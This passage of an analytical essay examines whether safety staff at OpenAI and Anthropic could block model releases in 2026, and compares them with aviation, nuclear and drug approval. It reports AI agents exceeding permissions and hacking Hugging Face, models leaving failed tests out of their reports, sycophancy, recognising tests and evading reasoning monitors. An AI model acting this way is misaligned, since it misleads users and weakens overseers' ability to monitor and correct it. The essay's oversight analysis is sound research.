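OpenAI denies that it disbanded the preparedness team that summer, but the division of the team's work is undisputed. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that separate leaders now handle hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run preparedness for about five months, moved to work on self-improving AI. Specialists may well know their own subjects better than a central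 team did, but someone still has to notice when a model is moderately worrying in all three areas.

David Robinson's departure in October 2026 bears more directly on launches, because he had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of them. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wrote in an Atlantic essay that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He wanted labs to work as rigorously as nuclear plants do.

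Robinson criticised OpenAI's practice of iterative deployment. He argued that it "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He cited the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. That may be true, but it doesn't really answer Robinson, because he was criticising the method of improving safeguards after each failure.

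He blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. A rule giving the people who write safety reports a minimum amount of time before each launch could still help with the sprinting.

### Reading the departures

People may resign because they lost an argument, got a better offer or came to see the risks differently. Leike said publicly that he had lost arguments. Lilian Weng, Heidecke's predecessor, later joined Murati's startup, but that move alone is not evidence about OpenAI's safety reviews. Bot Mutiny also mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over an alleged leak. The dismissals have no known connection to Robinson.

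Turnover at OpenAI is high outside safety too. The Next Web cites a count of twelve executives who left in 2026, and the chief revenue officer was among those who announced departures. A list of departed safety leaders is therefore weak evidence until someone compares it with departures from research and product teams. By Kokotajlo's figure, nearly half of a group left within months, which is more striking, but the figure is one former employee's estimate.

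Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back vested shares from former employees who criticised it, which gave anyone who signed one a strong financial reason to keep quiet. Their silence is therefore not good evidence that they left happy. Altman said he had been unaware of the clause, that the company had never enforced it, and that he would fix it.

When safety staff leave, for whatever reason, the next review can suffer. A new head of safety has to learn which tests are unreliable and which executives will listen, and an interim head may hesitate to strain relationships by blocking a release. But it is hard to trace a weak review to particular staff losses. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that OpenAI had reduced its safety workforce before the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, but the timing does not prove that the cuts caused the problem.

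### Protecting chips, staff and test time

A reader judging a lab should look first for a safety budget that the company fixes in advance as a share of its current total. The budget should list what counts towards the share, so the company can't meet it by relabelling ordinary product work as safety. A fixed share could leave chips idle in quiet weeks, but other teams could borrow them if the safety team could take them back at short notice.

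OpenAI's expanded monitoring of models during training and testing partly follows this design. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. If OpenAI runs twice as many of these models, the monitoring needs about twice as much computing power, so growth alone doesn't shrink its share as it would have shrunk the share promised in 2023. But the figure is an estimate, not a guarantee, and it doesn't cover long-term research or pre-release tests.

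The security of a safety team's staffing depends on who can dissolve the team or reassign its members. If the head of research can do either alone, the team has reason to worry about its future whenever it delays a model. Requiring a board committee's consent would make such changes harder but wouldn't prevent every reorganisation.

A minimum test period needs a clear starting point. Suppose a lab promises its testers three weeks before a launch on the 30th, but the engineers finish the model on the 23rd instead of the 9th. If the three weeks began on the 9th, when the testers had only an early version, the testers get one week with the final version. If the period begins when they receive the final version, the launch has to move to the middle of the next month.

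The rule should have written exceptions, because small updates need less testing time than new models and a fix that only adds protection may need to go out the same day. Someone other than the executive who set the launch date will also need the power to shorten the testing period in an emergency. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee could have that power. The system card could include the date testers received the final version, the release date, and the committee's reason for any shortening.

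## Checking whether the authority is used: launches held back and launches let through

Chips, staff and time help a safety team find problems, but the company may still ignore the team's findings. Between April and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each held back models that they could have released sooner. But in 2025 OpenAI had released an update that its own testers had doubts about, and in February 2026 it released a coding model that critics said needed more safeguards.

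A delay alone isn't evidence that safety staff have authority. Suppose the chief executive of one lab wants to release a model on Monday, but the head of safety refuses and the model waits three weeks. At a second lab, the chief executive reads similar test results and decides to wait three weeks, and the head of safety agrees. Both labs may publish the same announcement, and the public gets the same protection. But if the chief executive of the second lab is in more of a hurry next time, there may be nobody who can stop the release.

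To show that safety staff refused a launch, an outsider would need to know that they objected, that someone senior wanted to go ahead, and that the launch waited anyway. Kolter's testimony about two formally requested delays at OpenAI comes fairly close to showing this, though he said nobody pushed back.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations, which could use it to secure their own software. The company said it did this because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. Nothing public suggests that either the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer wanted a general release in April, so the limit looks more like an agreement between them than a refusal.

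Anthropic had another reason to wait. *AI 162 visions of Mythos* quotes the company as calling the model "very expensive" to run and promising to make it more efficient before any general release. A company gives up less when it holds back a product few customers could afford. But the danger was real. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the public evidence in June and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less sure that the model had become much better at finding them.

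Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June. Mowshowitz's *AI #172* says it had strong safeguards, including sending some requests to a weaker model. The restriction therefore lasted about two months, until Anthropic had protections it considered good enough.

The US government disagreed within days. On 12 June the Department of Commerce required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). On the seventh day of the suspension, Mowshowitz, in *AI #173*, put the odds of it ending by July at slightly below even. This hold had real consequences, but it isn't evidence of the safety staff's authority, because officials imposed it after Anthropic had approved the release.

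### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's slowdown in August followed a written rule more closely. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its upcoming Astra model. The company based this conclusion on tests over the previous few days and on expert assessments. The framework's rules for Critical models also apply during development, so OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements.

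OpenAI acted once it could not rule out that Astra was dangerous, without requiring the testers to prove that it was. Anthropic had applied the same burden of proof to Claude Opus 4. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, and it released the model two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning.

OpenAI used the time to test its protections. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of test requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test gave models very hard tasks and the chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving them. Sol, running without its normal safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI designed and ran these tests itself, but they are decent evidence that the model it released was safer in these respects than the one before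 it.

Astra was also harder to supervise. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that it was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information there. Forkast reports that two researchers, Tomek Korbak and Marcus Williams, publicly expressed deep concern about this. It calls their concern internal dissent, but being concerned about a trend isn't the same as opposing a release. OpenAI's framework has a threshold for hacking but none for how easily staff can monitor a model, so anyone who wanted to delay Astra for that reason would have had to make the case without a rule to cite.

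Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has the final decision under the framework, and he publicly supported the slowdown. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), he wrote on X that OpenAI had always promised to act if it felt that capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". This carried some competitive risk because Anthropic had announced the previous Friday that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. The August slowdown is therefore good evidence that the written condition mattered, but it can't show what would have happened if Altman had disagreed with the testers.

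### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that the company's researchers had voiced concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence makes an agent more useful when it meets a setback, but the agent may also try to get past deliberate limits.

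This is the best evidence among the 2026 cases that safety staff influenced a release. Researchers raised the problem, the model already existed, and the head of safety systems gave the public explanation. The timing was also inconvenient, because Altman was due to open OpenAI's annual developer conference the next day.

Even so, the public account doesn't show who made the decision or whether anyone senior argued for releasing the model. The researchers may have met little resistance, because OpenAI's leaders were already inclined to be careful. A week earlier, they had paused training of the company's most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and, in some cases, accessed government websites without permission. Altman had also joined other executives in calling for the industry to slow down.

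OpenAI may not have lost much by the decision either. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, written around the time of Astra's launch, describes GPT-6.1 as already existing and trainable "largely within a week". If that is right, OpenAI could drop one version and soon have another. A lab that had spent six months training a model would find it much harder to give that model up, so as training gets faster, holding back a single version becomes weaker evidence of a safety team's authority.

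OpenAI did not hold back every model labelled 6.1. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, reports safety results for a sibling model, including tests of whether it respected warnings and avoided deceiving users. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November.

It is unclear how GPT-6.2 passed where GPT-6.1 had failed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviews OpenAI's report on the new models. The models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. For example, an agent that could not run half of a program's tests might report the job as finished without mentioning the tests it could not run. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of noticing that it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading the software that monitors its reasoning.

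These headline results compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, the last Astra model OpenAI had released, not with GPT-6.1, which it had held back. They fit two different explanations. OpenAI may have corrected the unauthorised behaviour and judged the weaker reporting a smaller fault, or it may have accepted behaviour in November that it had refused in September, perhaps because its monitoring had improved. Publishing GPT-6.1's scores beside the others, along with the score a model needs to pass, would settle the question.

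Mowshowitz adds that a model that recognises tests may behave better in them than elsewhere, so similar scores could hide a decline in its behaviour outside tests. That seems right, and it means even a fixed threshold can get easier to pass over time.

### Anthropic's pause of November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive described several delays in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Some news reports conflated them. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) treats the six-week delay as applying to a release, but *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) makes clear that it applies to training. Anthropic had taken four measures.

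| What Anthropic delayed | How far the measure goes | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Anthropic has paused these releases, and some launches have slipped. | When Anthropic has improved its misuse classifiers, which block dangerous requests. |
| Initial training of the next generation of models | Training moves from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. | In January, unless Anthropic is dissatisfied with its progress on safety and security. |
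| Full internal use of one frontier model | Anthropic limited staff's use of the model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. | Amodei gives no date. |
| Use of a new frontier model in research on later models | Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. | Automatically, though Anthropic may lengthen the wait in future. |

The pause covers only the general release of new frontier models, which is narrower than some headlines suggested. People can keep using the models they already have. In describing the pause, Amodei did not rule out giving a new model to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

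The pause has no end date and will last until the classifiers are good enough. Johnson quotes Amodei as writing that they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Amodei did not give a score that the classifiers must reach, so outsiders will find it hard to check whether Anthropic improved them enough or simply decided to resume.

He also described the company's measures as voluntary and unilateral, so Anthropic can end them on its own. Somebody at the company must have tested the classifiers and found them inadequate, but the essay attributes both the finding and the decision to "we". The Responsible Scaling Officer may have refused to approve a release and Amodei may have given way, but it is just as possible that Amodei made the decision himself and the officer welcomed it.

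### Whether the holds are publicity

Critics say companies make these announcements because they are good for business, since calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises how capable it is. In June 2026, Anthropic urged labs to slow down or pause frontier research days after it had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares at a valuation close to $1 trillion. The timing led observers to connect the company's safety advocacy with its share sale, according to Fudan University (2026).

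The November announcement gave the critics more material. It came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and the shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The pause may not have caused the rise. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports weekend rumours that Anthropic had made an AI breakthrough in defeating encryption, and investors could have been reacting to those. But they clearly did not think the pause would seriously damage the company.

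*Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, by contrast, describes a scenario in which Anthropic's safety researchers find that several of its protections have failed at once. The company must stop releasing and training its best models, and loses perhaps $2 billion of its value a day, though that figure is a guess. Under that pressure, it probably looks for the cheapest fix. A safety team would most need its authority in that situation, and a pause that coincides with a jump in the share price can't show that the team would win then.

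The publicity charge is less convincing as a complete explanation. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards work, and by late November it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders from the teams that build its models. A company that only wanted favourable coverage could have got it with much less effort. The training delay also sets Anthropic back. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic will recover some of that time because smaller research projects continued, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026).

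The Wall Street Journal was the first to report OpenAI's delay to GPT-6.1 Astra. That makes a planned publicity exercise a little less likely, although companies sometimes give newspapers a story in advance.

Amodei claims that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is more cautious. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes doesn't, while at other times circumstances dictate its choice in ways that are hard to see from outside. This is probably the fairest reading of both Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 records.

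The motive for a delay matters less to the people it protects. People outside Anthropic can't misuse a model they can't use, whatever the company hoped to gain from the announcement. But motive matters a great deal for predicting the next decision, since a company that pauses launches because pausing is popular may stop doing so when it becomes unpopular. Delays that lost a company customers or let a rival get ahead are therefore stronger evidence of a safety team's authority, as are delays that came out later in court or through an investigation.

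### The GPT-4o update

The clearest case of OpenAI wrongly letting a launch through was its 25 April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and praised bad ideas. FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025) describes one user's proposal to sell ice online by sending customers ordinary water to refreeze. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

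OpenAI says some of its expert testers warned before the release that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the company's formal tests looked good, and an A/B test suggested that users liked the new version. None of the formal tests measured flattery. OpenAI released the model on the strength of the test results despite the testers' concerns, which it later called the wrong decision.

The testers could only advise. They were also at the same disadvantage as Facebook's integrity staff, because the harm they suspected made the product more popular. OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. If people enjoy flattery, a model with that fault will do better in an A/B test.

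Three days was a long time to leave this version up, given that ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI noted that many people had started asking it for deeply personal advice, and somebody in a mental-health crisis may act on bad advice within minutes. A supporter of gradual release could still argue that the system worked, since users complained and OpenAI put the old version back.

OpenAI's apology matters less than its promise to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unreliable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results are good. That gives a reviewer who can't yet measure a problem a rule to cite. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra 17 months later at least fits the new rule, since researchers' concerns about behaviour stopped the launch of a more capable model.

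### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High for hacking. The Midas Project, a campaign group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by using and releasing the model without the required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work alone for long periods. It said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could.

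No employee is publicly known to have objected to this release, so it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI listens to its safety staff. It better shows how much depends on who interprets a written condition. OpenAI's reading may match the framework's intended meaning, but the company decided on it when it had a finished product to sell, and that reading allowed the sale.

A lab could avoid this fairly easily by applying the stricter reading of an ambiguous sentence until someone other than the people planning the release has settled what it means. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee could settle it. This would sometimes delay a harmless model for a few days, but it would also give the company a good reason to write more clearly.

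### The Hugging Face incident and internal use

The most serious known failure at OpenAI in 2026, the break-in at Hugging Face, did not involve a launch. The agents involved were still in internal training and testing, and engineers did not understand the problem until the July audit.

OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some for Astra, which had not been involved in the incident. It resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls but held back some larger training runs for longer while it set new safety and security requirements. One large paused run restarted on 28 August, and some smaller experiments were still on hold on 1 September. OpenAI made these costly decisions promptly once it understood what had happened. Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that it reported in late July, according to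 *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

OpenAI believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If so, OpenAI's customers were using better-protected models than its own researchers. One would expect this of a company whose strictest checks come just before a launch, because those checks ensure that the product is safe at release, while in the months before, the only rules that apply are whatever the research teams follow.

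Suppose a lab finishes training a model on 1 March and plans to release it on 1 May. On 2 March, three thousand employees start using it as an agent to write code and run experiments. On 1 May, the head of safety vetoes the release because the model sometimes ignores limits on what it may do. The veto protects the public from the product, but by then the model has been working on the lab's own systems for 60 days and has written some of the code that will train its successor.

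It is easy to attach a rule to a launch, because a launch has a date, a product and a meeting. Internal use begins gradually, often before anyone has planned a product. Some dangers depend on release, such as a criminal asking the model for help with a weapon. But a model can exceed its permissions wherever it runs, and it may have fewer restrictions inside the company because researchers want to see what it can do.

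Some models never reach a launch decision. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed Model 2, a model it had no plans to release. Staff used it and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and producing data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A veto over releases would therefore not cover the model that seems best able to speed up Anthropic's research.

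Holding back a release can increase a lab's internal use of the model. A lab that can't sell its best model can still use it to build the next one, and can do research on the chips it would have needed to serve customers, so a pause on releases reduces its income more than it slows its research.

### Approval before internal use

Both labs have started adding earlier checks. In September 2026 OpenAI described "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" for Astra and similar models. "Blocking" presumably means that staff can't use a model until it passes, which would make this a much earlier form of sign-off. OpenAI doesn't specify in its overview who sets the pass mark or who can grant an exception, and under pressure those powers would matter more than the test.

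Anthropic's limits on one model's internal use show that it will sometimes restrict its own staff, even when this slows research. Its 14-day wait is more predictable because it applies to every model that advances the frontier, without anyone having to object first. The wait gives testers two weeks to find a problem, but unless they have the power to extend it, researchers can start using the model on the 15th day whatever the tests found. Amodei regards the wait as an experiment and favours a law requiring a longer one.

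A stronger rule would combine the fixed wait with a required approval. The lab could require approval when a model first gets access to the internet or to systems the company relies on, again before most staff can use it, and again before it does research on its successors. Testers would need an exemption to study the model in isolation beforehand. A single approval at the start would be simpler, but people often learn what a model is like only by working with it, so someone must also be able to withdraw an approval.

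This would slow researchers down, and they would have reason to resent it if the reviewers took weeks over every minor version. The lab could limit the rule to models clearly more capable than any already in use, and measure how long each review took.

### Counting refusals

A count of stopped launches misses the plans that people change because they expect a refusal. Suppose a lab's head of safety would refuse four of the ten models that teams propose in a year. Two of those four teams realise this and add safeguards before asking for approval. Another drops its plan. The fourth asks without changing its plan, and the head of safety refuses. The official count is one, although the head of safety's authority changed four decisions.

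A count of zero is even harder to interpret. It could mean that every team had learned to fix problems early, that reviewers approved everything, or that reviewers had no power to refuse. Model 2 presents the same difficulty. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have built it specially for internal tasks, found it too dangerous to release, or worried that releasing it would help competitors move faster. If managers never proposed a release because they expected the Responsible Scaling Officer to refuse, the officer's authority held the model back without leaving a record, but it played no part if they never wanted to sell the model.

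Companies also choose which delays to announce, which pushes the public count in the other direction. Executives have more reason to publicise a careful decision than a warning the company ignored. The GPT-4o testers' doubts became public only after the launch had gone wrong, and similar warnings about launches that happened to go well may never become public.

A lab could better measure its safety team's influence by tracking each proposed release from the first planning document. The record would include the intended date, every objection from safety staff, any change that followed, and who made the decision. It would still miss some influence, since few managers will write down that they abandoned a project because they feared the reviewers. An auditor could ask managers about this in private. The auditor should also examine the objections that preceded a few approvals, starting with models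 that the lab released soon after holding back a similar one. At OpenAI, the obvious first case would be GPT-6.2.

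## Independent sign-off in aviation, nuclear power and medicine

At AI labs, a safety officer who refuses a release relies mostly on rules that the company wrote and can change. In aviation, nuclear power and medicine, a company may not sell or run its product until somebody with legal authority has approved it. Some of these approvers work for the company, so these industries have had decades to learn how an employee can refuse an employer. Some approvers have also signed off on things they should have refused.

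### Aircraft certificates and company signers

A new airliner needs three kinds of approval from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), as Elias explains in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021). A type certificate covers the design, a production certificate covers the factory, and an airworthiness certificate covers one finished aircraft. The manufacturer has to show through engineering data, inspections and tests that the design meets published safety standards. Every aircraft it builds then has to match the approved design.

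The FAA does only a small part of this checking itself. US law lets it delegate the work to qualified employees of the manufacturer, who stay on the company's payroll but act for the FAA when they approve something. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Delegation makes sense because the company's engineers know the aircraft best and the FAA has a limited staff. The FAA was supposed to delegate routine matters and review new or safety-critical designs itself.

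### The Boeing 737 MAX

In March 2017 the FAA approved the 737 MAX as an amendment to a design it had first certified in 1967. The new version had flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Faulty readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

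The FAA delegated more of the certification work to Boeing as the project went on, from 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, for some 1,500 Boeing employees with delegated powers.

That same month, Boeing surveyed those employees. More than 520 replied, and 39% said they had felt undue pressure, most of them more than once. They mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of working for Boeing and the FAA at the same time. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, later told Congress that 97% of them understood how to report pressure. That figure is a fair measure of Boeing's training, but it doesn't show that reporting pressure helped.

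Some of the delegated employees raised problems with the MAX inside Boeing but did not tell the FAA, because no rule required them to. Their objections could therefore go no further than a Boeing manager. The House committee found that senior FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical staff, for example over the MAX's rudder cables.

People still disagree about how much the approval process was to blame. A special committee appointed by the US transportation secretary concluded that treating the MAX as a new design would not have made it safer. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the aircraft called this "utterly incorrect", because an amended design can avoid many newer safety rules. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. If they were right, honest signers could have followed every rule and still approved the aircraft,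 because a signer who checks a product against a standard will miss dangers the standard leaves out.

### The 2020 reform law

Federal rules had long required manufacturers to protect their delegated employees. The Code of Federal Regulations requires a company to give them "sufficient authority" and to keep conflicting duties and other interference away from them. Boeing's survey suggests that this general duty achieved fairly little.

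In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Under the section codified as *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* (2020), a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer personally faces a civil penalty for trying to influence an approval by harassing or threatening the employee delegated to make it. Giving the employee other work that conflicts with the approval also counts as interference. Employees must promptly report interference to a company office, which must investigate and pass the report to the FAA.

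The act also gave the FAA direct approval of each delegated employee and required it to appoint safety advisers to stay in touch with them, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”*. The FAA's *N 8100.19* sets out procedures for these employees to communicate freely with the regulator. An engineer who loses an argument at Boeing can now take it to the FAA, which addresses one of the clearest faults in the MAX case.

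The ban on interference covers only "blatant or egregious" behaviour, so a manager who quietly passes over a strict reviewer for promotion may not break it. The conflict of roles is also hard to remove. According to a Senate Commerce Committee document, an employee of the engine maker GE had to test engines on the FAA's behalf while also preparing them to pass, and the FAA was investigating continued undue pressure in Boeing's delegated unit.

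The FAA has since kept more of the difficult work for itself. When the FAA (2026) approved the MAX-7, a smaller version of the aircraft, in August 2026, it said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, crew alerts and other critical systems. It had also required Boeing to redesign the engine's anti-ice system. The review took almost a decade, a long time for a variant of an existing aircraft, but the delay gave Boeing time to fix real faults.

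### Taking back the final certificate

A regulator can take back a power it has delegated. The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, the latter because of poor production quality. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue them again for some aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). Over the next eight months the FAA found that production quality was comparable whichever of them issued the certificates, so it gave Boeing back the full power to issue them from 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026).

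The alternating weeks were a sensible test, and an AI lab could copy it by having its own staff and outside evaluators take turns reviewing similar models. But Boeing knew the FAA was watching it closely, and may become less careful once it no longer has to earn the power back. The test also covered only how well Boeing built each aircraft, so it would not have revealed a design fault like MCAS, which even a perfectly built MAX would have had.

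The FAA also limited how fast Boeing could build the 737 MAX. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Later that month the FAA refused to allow any increase in MAX production until Boeing had resolved its quality problems (FAA, 2024). It raised the limit from 38 aircraft a month to 42 in October 2025 (Yamat and Funk, 2025, *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production*) and approved 47 in May 2026 (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026, *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow*). Boeing's *737 ‘off and rolling’ toward higher production rate, CEO says* (2026) describes a final "capstone review" with the FAA before the increase to 47. Boeing's next target is 52 a month in 2027 (CAPA, *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*).

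A production cap, like the one the FAA ordered in 2024, reduces schedule pressure directly, which a signer inside the company can rarely do. In the summer of 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the 737 MAX, advised Boeing to halt the line temporarily because he thought the pace was endangering safety. Boeing kept the line running. He wrote to the board in February 2019, after the first crash, and got no reply. The House committee found no evidence that the production problems he described caused either crash, but his concern was reasonable and he had no power to act on it.

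The cap had little immediate effect, because a strike and several investigations kept production well below 38 a month for much of 2024. It mattered more in 2025, when Boeing reached the limit and had to satisfy the FAA before raising production further. The FAA also has reasons to approve Boeing's requests. "It's important for the country that Boeing is successful," its head, Bryan Bedford, told Shepardson (2026) in *FAA expects Boeing MAX 7 to be certified this summer*. A government that sees its AI labs as national champions would put an AI regulator under similar pressure.

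### Nuclear licences and quality staff

An American nuclear plant needs an operating licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The licence includes technical specifications that apply after the reactor starts. They limit how the plant may run and set out what its operators must do when equipment fails. If a required safety pump breaks, for example, the operators may have a few days to repair it before they must shut the reactor down. The people at the controls hold personal licences, which the NRC can suspend or revoke.

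The NRC also regulates the plant's internal checkers. Appendix B to 10 CFR 50 requires quality-assurance staff to have enough authority and "organizational freedom" to identify problems and verify the fixes. They must report to managers senior enough to give them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule" when either conflicts with safety. No one may inspect their own work. A plant can also set "hold points", stages at which work must stop until a designated person agrees that it can continue.

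A separate rule, 10 CFR 50.7, bars plants from firing or punishing employees for raising safety concerns with their managers or the NRC. Together these rules give quality staff much better written protection than safety staff had at Facebook or Twitter. But quality staff don't normally decide whether a reactor should keep running, and at Ohio's Davis-Besse plant, neither the company nor the regulator shut the reactor down in time.

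### The delayed inspection at Davis-Besse

Early in 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the lid of a reactor. In August the NRC asked plants with similar reactors about the condition of their tubes, and it wanted the most vulnerable plants inspected by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, asked to delay its inspection until the plant closed for refuelling in spring 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but the agency accepted a compromise that let it run until 16 February.

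In March 2002 workers discovered that acid in leaking cooling water had eaten a roughly football-sized hole through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only the lid's stainless-steel lining, less than half an inch thick, still held back the high-pressure water inside. Nobody was hurt, but the plant stayed closed for two years.

The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the agency had agreed to the delay largely to save FirstEnergy money. The inspector general also criticised the NRC for seeming to demand absolute proof of a safety problem before closing a plant. The agency's chairman rejected the finding about cost. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found that the NRC had no specific guidance for deciding whether to shut down a plant and had used guidance meant for another purpose.

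A company that applies for a nuclear licence has to show that its plant is safe, but once Davis-Besse was running, NRC officials behaved as if the burden was on them to show it was dangerous. A rule for AI releases would also need to state what evidence would require a lab to withdraw a model already in use.

FirstEnergy's staff had also given the NRC misleading information about earlier inspections of the lid. In 2006 the company's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. Prosecutors charged no senior executives, but juries later convicted an engineer and an engineering manager and acquitted a contractor. The engineer, Andrew Siemaszko, said the company had fired him for raising concerns.

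### The refusal of thalidomide

Drug regulation has the best-known example of a reviewer who kept withholding approval and was right. In September 1960 the Richardson-Merrell company asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to let it sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the previous month.

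Under the 1938 drug law, the company could start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected, so Kelsey had a veto in the sense used earlier. She thought the evidence of safety was poor and kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. The company called, wrote and visited about 50 times and complained to her superiors, who supported her. Early in 1961 she read a British report that the drug damaged patients' nerves, and she asked whether it could also harm a fetus.

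By the end of that year, doctors in Germany and Australia had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The drug harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide. The company withdrew its American application in March 1962.

Kelsey's refusal didn't keep the drug out of the country completely. Richardson-Merrell had already given more than two million tablets to over 1,000 American doctors for what it called research, which the law barely regulated. The FDA confirmed 17 affected births in the United States, some involving pills from abroad. A company that can distribute a product widely as a trial can avoid much of the effect of a refusal. Google similarly treated Bard as a preview that did not need the usual reviews.

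In October 1962, Congress required companies to provide evidence that a drug worked and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval before selling it. The law also gave the government more control over drug trials. The approval requirement replaced the FDA's veto with sign-off, so reviewers no longer had to keep finding reasons to restart the review clock to hold a drug back.

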